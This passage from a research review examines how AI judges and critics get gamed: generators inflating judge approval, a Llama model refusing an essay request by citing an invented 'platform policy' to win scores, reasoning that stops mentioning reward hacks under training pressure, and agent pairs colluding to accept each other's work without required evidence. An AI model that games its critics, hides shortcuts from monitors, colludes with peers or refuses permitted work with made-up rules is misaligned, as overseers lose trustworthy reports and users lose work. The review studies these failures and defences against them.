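| Qwen3-4B, the generator's own model | 65.1% | 90.6% |
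| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama, all accepting | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Even a panel of three judges that required unanimous approval passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, and the average over three runs was 65%. Of the 255 answers that newly gained approval from all three judges, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted.

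Shared error contributed to the panel's failure, but less after training than before. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would have passed 24% of these answers before training and 47% afterwards, the product of the judges' individual pass rates. It actually passed 44% and 55%. After training, the panel failed mainly because the individual judges accepted so many of these answers.

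Using the panel's unanimous approval as the reward did not help either. Accuracy did not change, while the panel's false-acceptance rate rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no role in the reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

Zhou's explanation is that every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge becomes more likely to accept an answer as its plausibility rises, so does any panel in which an extra vote in favour can never cause a rejection. Changing the voting rule can move the threshold, but training can still get wrong answers past it by making them look more plausible. Zhou assumes that a single signal affects all the judges, and the small rise for Llama suggests that some respond to it much more than others.

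### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to work out the problem before grading left the false-acceptance rate at 0.719 when the generator's answer was already in view. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, a procedure known as commit-first judging. The rate fell to 0.012, even though the generator's answer was still visible.

Both tests used the 128-question set, so 0.012 corresponds to about one accepted error. In a larger test that supports the result, the judge solved all 1,319 questions without seeing the generator's answers and accepted only exact matches. It passed about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

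Commit-first judging works because looking plausible no longer helps a wrong answer. It passes only if the judge independently makes the same mistake. If s is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong, and c the chance that a wrong judge gives the same wrong answer, the false-acceptance rate is

f = (1 − s) × c ≤ 1 − s

The judge solved 93% of the problems, so if it were working independently it would pass at most 7% of wrong answers. By this test, its actual rate of 71.9% shows that the generator's answer was influencing its supposed recalculation.

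A resemblance between critic and generator could weaken the defence by raising c. The measured rates imply that c was only about 0.17 here, even though both roles used the same weights. The judge could solve 93% of the problems, while the format imposed on the generator limited it to about 20%, so they had few errors in common. Two related models under the same conditions might share many more. If the judge solved half of the problems and shared 60% of its errors with the generator, the average that Kim and colleagues found on one multiple-choice leaderboard, it would pass 30% of the wrong answers.

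When the training reward was based on the judge's blind solution, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This stopped the inflation but did not make the generator better at maths, as accuracy stayed nearly flat.

*Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) tested the procedure on small programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 programs in 12 rounds, and after each round the search kept the two best as examples for the next. Half of each program's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. Hidden tests measured whether the programs were correct.

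One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs failed the hidden tests but got at least 0.8 out of 1 from the judge. Many merged intervals that didn't touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4. The judge once quoted the faulty line as a reason for giving full marks. Commit-first judging reduced both counts to zero, because the solution Opus had committed to was correct.

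On the other informative task, reading durations written as text, the number of highly rated but faulty programs rose under commit-first judging from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. Opus had committed to a program that accepted badly formed input, and the search favoured programs that did the same. Only two of the four tasks were hard enough to reveal an effect, so the experiment shows that the defence can backfire but not how often.

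A larger judge was not necessarily safer. When the models were asked to write the interval program themselves, Opus succeeded in one of three attempts, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time. With Haiku as an ordinary judge, only 4 of the 96 programs scored well but failed the hidden tests. Gozel also examined 24 default judge configurations from eight popular evaluation tools. None used commit-first judging, and nine used the kind of instruction under which Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.

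### Judges that reason before they score

Commit-first judging needs answers that software can compare, which rules out most writing tasks. Liu, Yu and colleagues asked whether a judge that reasons at length is harder to exploit on general instructions, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train judges built on the smaller Qwen3 models.

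Non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The generators trained against these judges were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.

On fixed answers, the two kinds of judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b to a similar degree. The largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the largest reasoning judge 89.3, where 100 means perfect agreement. Training generators against them produced very different results. With non-reasoning judges, most generators eventually got the maximum score from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell, as in the 2022 curves. Larger judges delayed the fall but none prevented it.

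With reasoning judges, the scores from gpt-oss-120b also kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 training steps. The Llama generator trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had found a trick that worked on both judges. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits worth changing, it refused, claiming that "platform policy" forbade writing text. It then printed a line suggesting that its response was over, praised its own refusal and made up a policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy throughout. They rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target the trick, without success.

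The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. This Llama generator, a small model, scored 89.6% on creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama generator, trained against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its answers included invented requirements, which GPT-4.1 tended to treat as if the user had set them.

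The imitation stage seems to have made gpt-oss-120b vulnerable. When the researchers left it out, the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, but generators trained against that judge scored well only with it and poorly with gpt-oss-120b. One explanation, which Liu and colleagues did not test directly, is that a judge that imitates another model's reasoning also acquires its weaknesses, so an exploit found on one works on the other. If so, a strong model is a poor check on any critic that learned from it. The success with GPT-4.1 is weak evidence of a more general weakness, since that model also comes from OpenAI.

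### Two case reports

The experiments so far were designed to study reward hacking, but developers also run into it by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that arose during a comparison of reward mixtures. One run trained Qwen3-4B on questions from HotpotQA, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with the correct one. After about 400 training steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

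At the end of training, Su tested the model on a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions. GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer or its main words. Repeating the grading five times gave almost the same results, which rules out random variation in the judge as the cause of the gap. The model had started to add headings, bullet points and made-up "Key context" sections to its answers.

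To isolate the effect of layout, Su had GPT-4o reformat the answers of several models without changing their content, then grade them again. The original model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. On HotpotQA, where the hacked model had learned its style, reformatting lowered that model's score from 50.7% to 46.7%. If GPT-4o left the content alone, as instructed, these results support the view that layout was raising the scores. GPT-4o had the correct answers in its prompt throughout, so giving a learned critic an answer key does not by itself make it reliable.

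Only one of the 16 runs went wrong, although all of them used the same judge and one of the others trained the larger Qwen3-8B on the same questions. Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt that asks only whether two answers mean the same thing, and saw no further hacking in many more runs. The shorter prompt may have helped, but a fault that appeared once in 16 runs could also have failed to recur for some time by chance.

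The other case concerns a model's written reasoning, which some critics use as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Google analysed a small existing training run, which did not contribute to any production model, to estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on that reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

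During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in line with those features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the scoring process, mentions of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

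When a critic reads a model's reasoning and its verdict affects the reward, the model can learn to stop admitting shortcuts in that reasoning. The critic then loses its evidence, but this would look like an improvement to anyone relying on it. Developers can easily overlook that the reward function has access to the reasoning. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the written reasoning of its Mythos model to the reward function, and also affected two earlier models.

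### How much relatedness adds

Reward hacking doesn't require the generator and critic to be related. Su's Qwen generator exploited GPT-4o, and the Llama generator in the reasoning-judge experiments exploited a judge built on Qwen.

It is harder to establish whether a shared origin makes hacking worse. In the closest comparison, Zhou trained a Qwen generator against a Llama judge in several runs. By the end, the judge overstated accuracy by 0.40, with a spread of 0.09 between runs. When Qwen models of several sizes learned from their own verdicts, they overstated accuracy by 0.53 to 0.64 on a test set of the same size.

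However, the Llama judge was stricter from the start. Its verdicts in the larger test imply a gap of about 0.33 before training, compared with 0.51 for Qwen3-4B judging itself. That difference of 0.18 is about as large as the one after training, so the comparison gives little evidence that a shared origin sped up the hacking. It can't rule this out either, because the starting and final figures come from different sets of questions.

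Training against Qwen3-4B cut that model's rate of rejecting wrong answers by 73%. Among the judges that only re-scored the answers, the rate fell by 60% for Qwen3-8B, 46% for Qwen3-14B, 65% for Gemma and 17% for Llama. Gemma's rate fell more than those of both larger Qwen models, which would not be expected if family were the main factor. Llama's smaller drop could reflect its ancestry or its stricter judgments.

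Liu and colleagues used the same Qwen3 judges for all three generators, and the non-reasoning judges failed with the Llama generator as well as with the two Qwen ones. The Llama generator also scored better on Arena-Hard than the Qwen generators, but the three differ in ability and earlier training, so this doesn't show that unrelated generators find better exploits. In tests without training, *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that seeing the reasoning behind an answer affected a model's pass rates more than having written the answer did. When the model saw the reasoning, its pass rates were similar for its own answers and another model's.

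To measure the effect of relatedness directly, researchers would need to train copies of one generator against two judges that start with the same ability and false-acceptance rate, where only one judge is related to the generator. None of these experiments used judges matched in this way. Researchers would also need many runs for each judge, since two of Zhou's five Gemma runs and 15 of Su's 16 runs showed no hacking.

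## Shared context and repeated mutual checking

A generator and its critic can drift towards passing bad work even when neither model's weights change. In Zhou's training runs, the generator learned how to get higher scores from its judge through changes to its weights. During ordinary use, the drafts, scores and feedback in the context window can have a similar effect on the generator, and they can also influence the critic.

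### One model as author and judge

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of reward hacking in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. They started with 23 college application essays written by people. A language model acting as judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 using a rubric and suggested improvements. The same model, with a different prompt, then rewrote the essay as its author. The cycle ran five times. Researchers call reward hacking in such a loop "in-context" because only the text in the context window changes.

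Human raters provided the reference scores, using the same rubric. Three raters scored each essay, and none saw two versions of the same essay. The researchers also ran an "offline" judge, the same model scoring one essay at a time without any history.

When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The raters agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving, but their scores for depth, detail and style either levelled off after the first rewrite or declined. The offline judge had the same weights as the author, yet its scores stayed close to the human ones, so sharing a model was not enough to cause the inflation.

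Pan and colleagues then varied whether the author and judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. The judge's scores diverged from the human scores when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and diverged more with three rounds than with one. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap between judge and human scores was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

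This evidence is fairly limited because each setting had only 23 essays. A gap that isn't statistically significant in one setting may not be smaller than a significant gap in another. The same model also played both roles throughout, so the experiment can't show whether an unrelated judge with the same history would have inflated its scores.

The effect was weaker in GPT-4. Its scores were still too high in the middle rounds, but the human scores rose in the later ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, with a test suite as the check. Coding agents repeatedly revised their programs against visible tests, and hidden tests then checked the same features in combination. Nearly all the programs passed the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but every model still did worse on them than on the visible ones, and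 more rounds of revision did not reliably help. A test suite is not a learned critic, so this supports only the general point that greater ability reduces such hacking but does not end it.

The adaptation can also build up in a prompt that developers reuse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system whose revised prompt adopted a judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge passed 80.0% of explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) calls this kind of revision legal in form but empty of meaning.

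### What history does to a critic

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code patches and other actions. Sometimes the patch appeared in a new conversation, as text from the user. Other times the model rated the patch in the same reply where it wrote it, or in its next turn. The models tended to be more lenient when the patch was part of their own earlier output.

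The leniency was greatest for bad work. In a new conversation, the model rated a working patch above a failing one about 99% of the time. The rate fell to 92% when the patch was in the model's previous turn and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in one reply. The bias was much smaller, or absent, when researchers placed another model's patch in the same position. A developer who tests a critic on stock examples could therefore miss the bias.

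Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Chae and colleagues' authorship labels had a somewhat larger effect, but on a different task. Khullar and colleagues call the leniency a collusion-like failure in models that are very unlikely to be scheming.

Seeing a low previous score can also make a critic harsher. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave judges 20 fixed texts with a note describing each as a revision and stating its previous score. The researchers chose that score at random from below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of eight models gave lower scores with the note than without it. Claude-4.5-Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and it passed 22 percentage points fewer texts. The experiment did not include high previous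 scores, so it doesn't show whether they raise later ones.

The evidence that starting a new session for the review helps is mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents, scripts and pieces of code, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the review in a new session.

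A developer who withholds earlier drafts and scores from a critic should still show it the task's instructions and sources. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a system revise its answers using reports from a judge that could not see the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise without any report raised the share to 87%, and giving it an exact list of the failed requirements raised it to 90%.

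### The peer-verification game

Feedback on a critic's own verdicts can also change its standards. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, using a game in which two AI agents check each other's work. *PROVE* uses the same game and describes it in detail.

In each of ten episodes, each agent completes its own task, such as finding a bug or searching a database. The agents then exchange messages, and each decides whether to accept or reject the other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received its partner's complete log, a record of every tool call. Logs usually run from 3,000 to 17,000 characters. In the main version of the game, each agent can send only five messages of 200 characters, so the log never fits and the rule requires both agents to reject every time.

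After the verdicts, the software tells each agent whether its verdict matched the true quality of its partner's work, regardless of whether the agent followed the rule. In the *PROVE* experiments, the agents solved about 87% of their tasks, so an agent that followed the rule usually received the message "You reached the wrong verdict." Each agent then writes a private reflection, which it can read in later episodes along with the rest of its history.

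In 93.6% of runs across ten models, both agents accepted each other's work without using the log in at least one episode. They never did so in the first episode. On ten of the game's task sequences, the share of episodes with mutual acceptance ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks but had one of the highest shares, at 82%.

The reflections show how the change happened. Of 100 Qwen3.6-27B agents, 98 wrote a reflection that loosened the rule before they first accepted without the log. An agent that had been rejecting accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a reflection, compared with 11.4% after one that left the rule unchanged. A language model classified the reflections, so these rates depend partly on its judgment.

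### Why accepting without evidence pays

A verdict earns 10 points if it matches the true quality of the partner's work and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability that the partner's work is correct. For an agent without the log, the expected rewards are

accept: 10p

reject: 10(1 − p)

Accepting pays more whenever p is above one half. At 87%, it earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

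A designer might try to fix this by penalising the acceptance of wrong work. The analysis in *PROVE* gives a right verdict +1 and a wrong one −1, then subtracts a further penalty λ when an agent accepts wrong work. The expected rewards become

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Accepting still pays more as long as

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p)

At p = 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48/0.13, so the penalty must be about 11 times the reward for a right verdict. On the game's scale, where the two outcomes differ by 10 points instead of 2, that is about 57 points. If the partner is right 95% of the time, λ must exceed 36. A more reliable partner requires a larger penalty because the agent incurs it less often.

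A penalty for breaking the rule can be much smaller. If every acceptance without the log carries a penalty of L points, whether or not the work is correct, rejecting scores higher once L exceeds 10(2p − 1). This threshold is 7.4 points at p = 0.87 and never exceeds 10. The designer then only has to check whether the log arrived, which software can do.

### What survives a change of reward or partner

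*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether mutual acceptance stops when its cause does. The experiment used a shorter version of the game, with code-checking tasks and two rounds of messages. For each of three models, Cahyono saved the histories of 15 pairs when both agents had accepted without the log for the second time. Each pair then resumed from its saved history under several conditions. The table shows the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

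| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops without notice | 78 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| 10-point penalty with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops and both memories are erased | 0 | 0 | 0 |
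| New pairs that never had a reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward was necessary to start the behaviour, but the agents' memory could sustain it without the reward. The part of the memory that mattered varied by model. Deleting past messages ended mutual acceptance for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% of episodes for Gemini and had no effect on DeepSeek.

The penalty results are harder to interpret. A 10-point penalty for accepting makes rejection the better choice for any single verdict. But each agent also earns 10 points when its partner's verdict on its work is right. If each agent's work is right 87% of the time, two agents that accept each other's work expect 7.4 points each after the penalty, and two that reject expect 2.6. An agent that rejects while its partner accepts expects 10, and the partner expects 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both agents do better if they cooperate but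 each can gain by defecting. The agents may have kept accepting out of habit or to keep their partner's cooperation.

Replacing one agent helps to separate these explanations. Cahyono erased one agent's memory and stopped the reward. The reset agent never accepted without the log, so acceptance was no longer mutual. The other agent still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. It did this despite getting nothing in return, which points to a learned habit.

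When the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept as well. Mutual acceptance returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs returned to mutual acceptance every time, whether one or both agents were new.

These rates may overstate how persistent the behaviour is, because Cahyono resumed only pairs that had started accepting within ten episodes. The behaviour also varied by task. In a small trial with database searches, GPT-6-Luna pairs accepted each other's work in only 1 of 25 episodes after learning that the reward had stopped.

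### Same-model and mixed pairs

*Sticky Collusion* also compared same-model pairs with mixed pairs. The next table counts the runs in which both agents accepted without the log at least twice within five episodes. It covers pairs in which both agents started without memories and the reward was on.

| Pair | Runs with repeated mutual acceptance |
|---|---|
| Two GPT-6-Luna agents | 2 of 15 |
| Two Gemini agents | 4 of 15 |
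| Two DeepSeek agents | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna and Gemini | 3 of 30 |
| GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek | 14 of 30 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 21 of 30 |

Overall, 47% of the same-model runs and 42% of the mixed runs reached this point. The rate for each mixture with DeepSeek fell between the rates for its two models, while the rate for the mixture of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini was slightly below both. How readily each model accepts seems to matter more than whether the two match. Bringing in a different model also didn't reliably stop a relapse. When one agent kept its memory, mutual acceptance returned in 69 of 90 runs with a newcomer of another model, and in 43 of 60 with a newcomer of the same model.

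This comparison covers only three models, so it can't rule out a modest effect of relatedness. But it shows that mixing models is a weak defence when the reward pushes them all towards the same behaviour.

### Whether "collusion" is the right word

One objection is that the game forces the agents into a conflict, because they are told to maximise reward while following the rule but are marked wrong for following it. A human reviewer in their position might also conclude that the rule was a mistake. Cahyono calls accepting a summary "a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed". When Cahyono removed the message limit and planted faults in one agent's work, partners that had been accepting blindly showed they could still check, passing only 2 of 135 faulty pieces.

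The impossible rule does not explain everything, though. In other runs in *PROVE*, the agents could send complete logs, yet untrained Qwen agents still accepted without a complete log in 47.5% of their verdicts. A looser test of whether the log had arrived lowers this to 35.0%. The reward did not depend on the evidence in these runs either, so accepting blindly still earned reward. The conflict also does not justify continuing after the reward has stopped.

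The word "collusion" describes the outcome better than the motive. Without a penalty, an agent benefits from accepting no matter what its partner does, so neither agent needs an agreement. Even so, in 5 of the 15 Gemini histories and 4 of the 15 DeepSeek histories, the messages contained an explicit agreement when mutual acceptance began. None of the GPT-6-Luna histories contained one.

The agents were also open about their behaviour, at least in Cahyono's further tests of GPT-6-Luna. An auditor asked agents that had been accepting work blindly whether the complete log had arrived, and warned that their partner would lose 10 points if they honestly answered "no". All 60 answers were honest. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, these agents accepted the wrong work in only 2 of 27 cases. For most pairs, the behaviour is closer to reward hacking through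 memory than to a conspiracy, although the wrong work still passes.

### Rewarding the evidence behind a verdict

*PROVE* uses a training method that removes the reward for lucky guesses. An agent with the complete log earns +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Without the complete log, it earns 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, even if the work is correct, so rejecting is better whatever the value of p. Software checks whether the log has arrived by comparing it with the messages, which requires no learned critic. The agents still see the game's original feedback, and the new reward is used only to update their weights.

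The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each, then tested it on new task sequences of ten episodes. Mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, while the agents solved about as many of their own tasks as before. Maintaining that task performance depended on also rewarding the agents for solving their tasks. After a third of the training, agents without this reward solved 80.8% of their tasks, compared with 86.7% for agents with it.

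Training made the agents less responsive to feedback that contradicted the rule. After being marked wrong for rejecting, they wrote a reflection that loosened the rule 32% of the time, down from 78%. They acted on such a reflection in the next episode 9% of the time, down from 72%. When paired with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for an untrained agent in the same position. The researchers found similar results when they reworded the rule or changed the message limit, but they did not test the trained agents on a different kind of verification.

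Training taught the agents to follow the rule, but it did not clearly make them better at recognising bad work. When the log could not fit, the published percentages imply that untrained agents passed 21 of 26 wrong answers and trained agents passed 1 of 26. The trained agents also rejected 164 of 174 correct answers, as the rule required. When agents could send complete logs, the trained ones passed 15 of 28 wrong answers, compared with 18 of 26 before training. With so few answers, that difference is too small to show that they got better at finding errors.

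## When critic and generator are trained together

A generator trained against a frozen critic can exploit weaknesses that never change. Developers can instead keep training the critic alongside the generator, but the critic then needs its own reward, and some rewards teach it to approve bad work. In the experiments below, the choice of reward had clearer effects than whether the critic and generator shared a model.

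### The case for a similar critic

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation*, found that models that were better at generation also tended to be better evaluators, and they used one set of weights for both generator and critic. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) did the same in *Escaping the Verifier*, where they expected that a critic would have to be at least as capable as the generator to tell the generator's answers from an expert's on hard questions. A copy of the generator meets that requirement without requiring a larger model.

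The critic also has to keep up as the generator changes. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to write test cases that expose faults in programs. When they froze the critic, the share of its tests that exposed a real fault fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds. With continued training, the share stayed above 39%. The drop probably wasn't due to the generator making fewer faults, because the trained critic kept finding them in a generator that ended up slightly better.

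Using the generator's current weights is one way to keep up. In *AudioRSI* (2026), a system for reasoning about sound, a copy of the generator compares each answer with the others in its group. The critic's part of the reward is

R(k) = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ r(k, j)

where K is the number of answers, the sum runs over all answers j other than k, and r is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The system adds this to a separate reward for the outcome, with equal weight. If the outcome reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the critic can at most bring a wrong answer level with a right one. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* is a general-purpose example. The model acts as its own critic on tasks such as research reports, using written criteria, and also trains on tasks that software can check.

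In DeepSeekMath-V2, the improving generator supplied training data for the verifier. Shao and colleagues had the verifier analyse each new proof several times, then used further assessments to confirm any flaws it reported. Each proof received the lowest score backed by enough confirmed analyses. If no analysis found a real flaw, the proof was labelled correct. Unclear cases were sent to experts or discarded. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. The labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks, but a proof whose flaw every analysis missed would enter the training data labelled as correct.

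Work on self-prediction by Binder and colleagues suggests that a critic may also have better information about a model like itself than an unrelated critic would, although predicting behaviour is a different task from finding errors. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) tested a related claim about writing advice. They trained three critics, each to advise a different model, then used all three to help train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained to advise Qwen3-8B raised that model's score on a writing benchmark by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained to advise Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained to advise Llama-3.2-3B. All three critics started from the same Qwen3-8B weights, so the differences show the value of training with a particular generator, not of sharing its ancestry.

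Cai and colleagues compared shared and separate weights more directly. On a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that played both roles reached 41.3% accuracy, and a version with separate models reached 39.4%. Sharing weights saved memory, but the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, because each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9 points from sampling the test questions.

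Sharing weights also has a known drawback, because the two roles' training objectives can conflict, as they do when a policy and value function share a network. Some later reinforcement-learning methods separated those two networks or trained them in different phases to reduce the interference. Unwanted traits might also pass between the roles. The subliminal-learning experiments hint at this, but they tested imitation rather than scoring.

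### What the critic's reward teaches it

Suppose a critic can pass or reject an answer, and its verdict always stands. The table gives its reward under three possible schemes.

| Answer | Verdict | Critic receives the generator's score | Critic earns 1 for matching an anchor | Critic earns 1 for a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Reject | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Pass | 1 | 0 | 0 |
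| Wrong | Reject | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A critic that receives the generator's score does best by passing everything, while one rewarded for rejections does best by objecting to everything. If the second critic has to persuade a separate judge, it gains from exaggerating faults whenever the judge believes it. Only the anchored reward gives the critic a reason to tell right answers from wrong ones.

The peer-verification game showed that even an anchored reward can favour a lenient critic when most answers are right. Developers may therefore need to give wrong answers extra weight when training the critic.

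Rewarding a model only for right answers does not reliably make it a good critic. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) describes a model that checks each step of its own reasoning as it works. When reinforcement learning rewarded only its answers and their format, the model detected 31.6% of faulty steps. Adding a reward for accurate critiques raised this to 57.3%. GPT-5-mini supplied the reference verdicts on the steps and was right about 90% of the time on a sample with known answers.

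The anchor may also cover only part of what the critic writes. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) notes that a reward for correct verdicts also reinforces critiques that reach the right verdict through faulty steps. To address this, a model revises the original answer several times using the critique. If the revisions tend to be right, the critique probably identified the real problem, and it earns a higher reward.

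DeepSeekMath-V2 has a similar safeguard for self-assessment. The generator writes a proof and then an analysis of its flaws, and a separate verifier assesses both. If the output has the required format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ the generator's own score and m the quality of the analysis. A proof that scores 0 earns 0.24 if the generator describes its faults accurately, and nothing if the generator calls it perfect. For a proof that scores 0.5, an accurate analysis raises the reward to 0.62, while a claim of perfection earns at most 0.50. The generator therefore gains by admitting faults, provided that the verifier can see them.

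Research reports have no answer key, and Zhu and colleagues used agreement as part of their training signal. Their evaluator chooses the criteria for each question, and the solver then searches for evidence and writes several reports. The evaluator's scores provide the solver's reward, but the evaluator's own reward is the average agreement between the reports' conclusions. That reward does not favour true conclusions over false ones, so criteria that led every report to the same false conclusion would earn the maximum. The researchers describe agreement as a measure of stability, not of correctness. A fixed controller limits which criteria the evaluator can choose, and the evaluator can search for its own evidence. Report quality improved consistently on research benchmarks.

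### Critics that guide revisions

Many critics give advice as well as a verdict, and a natural way to reward advice is by whether it leads to a better answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Critique-RL* that this indirect reward produced poor critics. In their setup, a generator answers a mathematics question, the critic comments and the generator revises its answer. Both started from the same base model, but only the critic continued to learn.

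Researchers tried three indirect rewards for the critic, each based on the revised answer. The first gave 1 point if the revised answer was right, and the second gave the change in correctness from the first answer to the revision. Both made the critic too cautious, so it protected right answers but repaired few wrong ones. These two rewards differ only by the correctness of the first answer, which the critic can't affect, so they favour the same advice. The third gave 1 point for repairing a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a right one. It led to more repairs but also put more right answers at risk of being made wrong.

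This can happen when the critic can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose 70% of first answers are right, and suggesting a change repairs 20% of the wrong answers but spoils 10% of the right ones. Leaving every answer alone gives 70% accuracy, while always suggesting a change gives 69%, so a reward for final accuracy favours leaving answers alone. Under the other reward, leaving answers alone scores 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, while always suggesting a change scores 0.2 × 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.186. That reward therefore favours always suggesting a change, even though this lowers accuracy.

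Xi and colleagues therefore trained their critic in two stages. The first stage rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts on the first answer, judged against the answer key. The second stage rewarded it for correct revisions. It also gave a smaller reward for correct verdicts and penalized the critic for moving too far from its stage-one version. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH benchmark.

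| Critic's training | Accuracy after revision | Accuracy of the critic's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation of example critiques | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| CTRL, an earlier method with an indirect reward | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Stage one only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Stage two only | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, without the safeguards for verdicts in stage two | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

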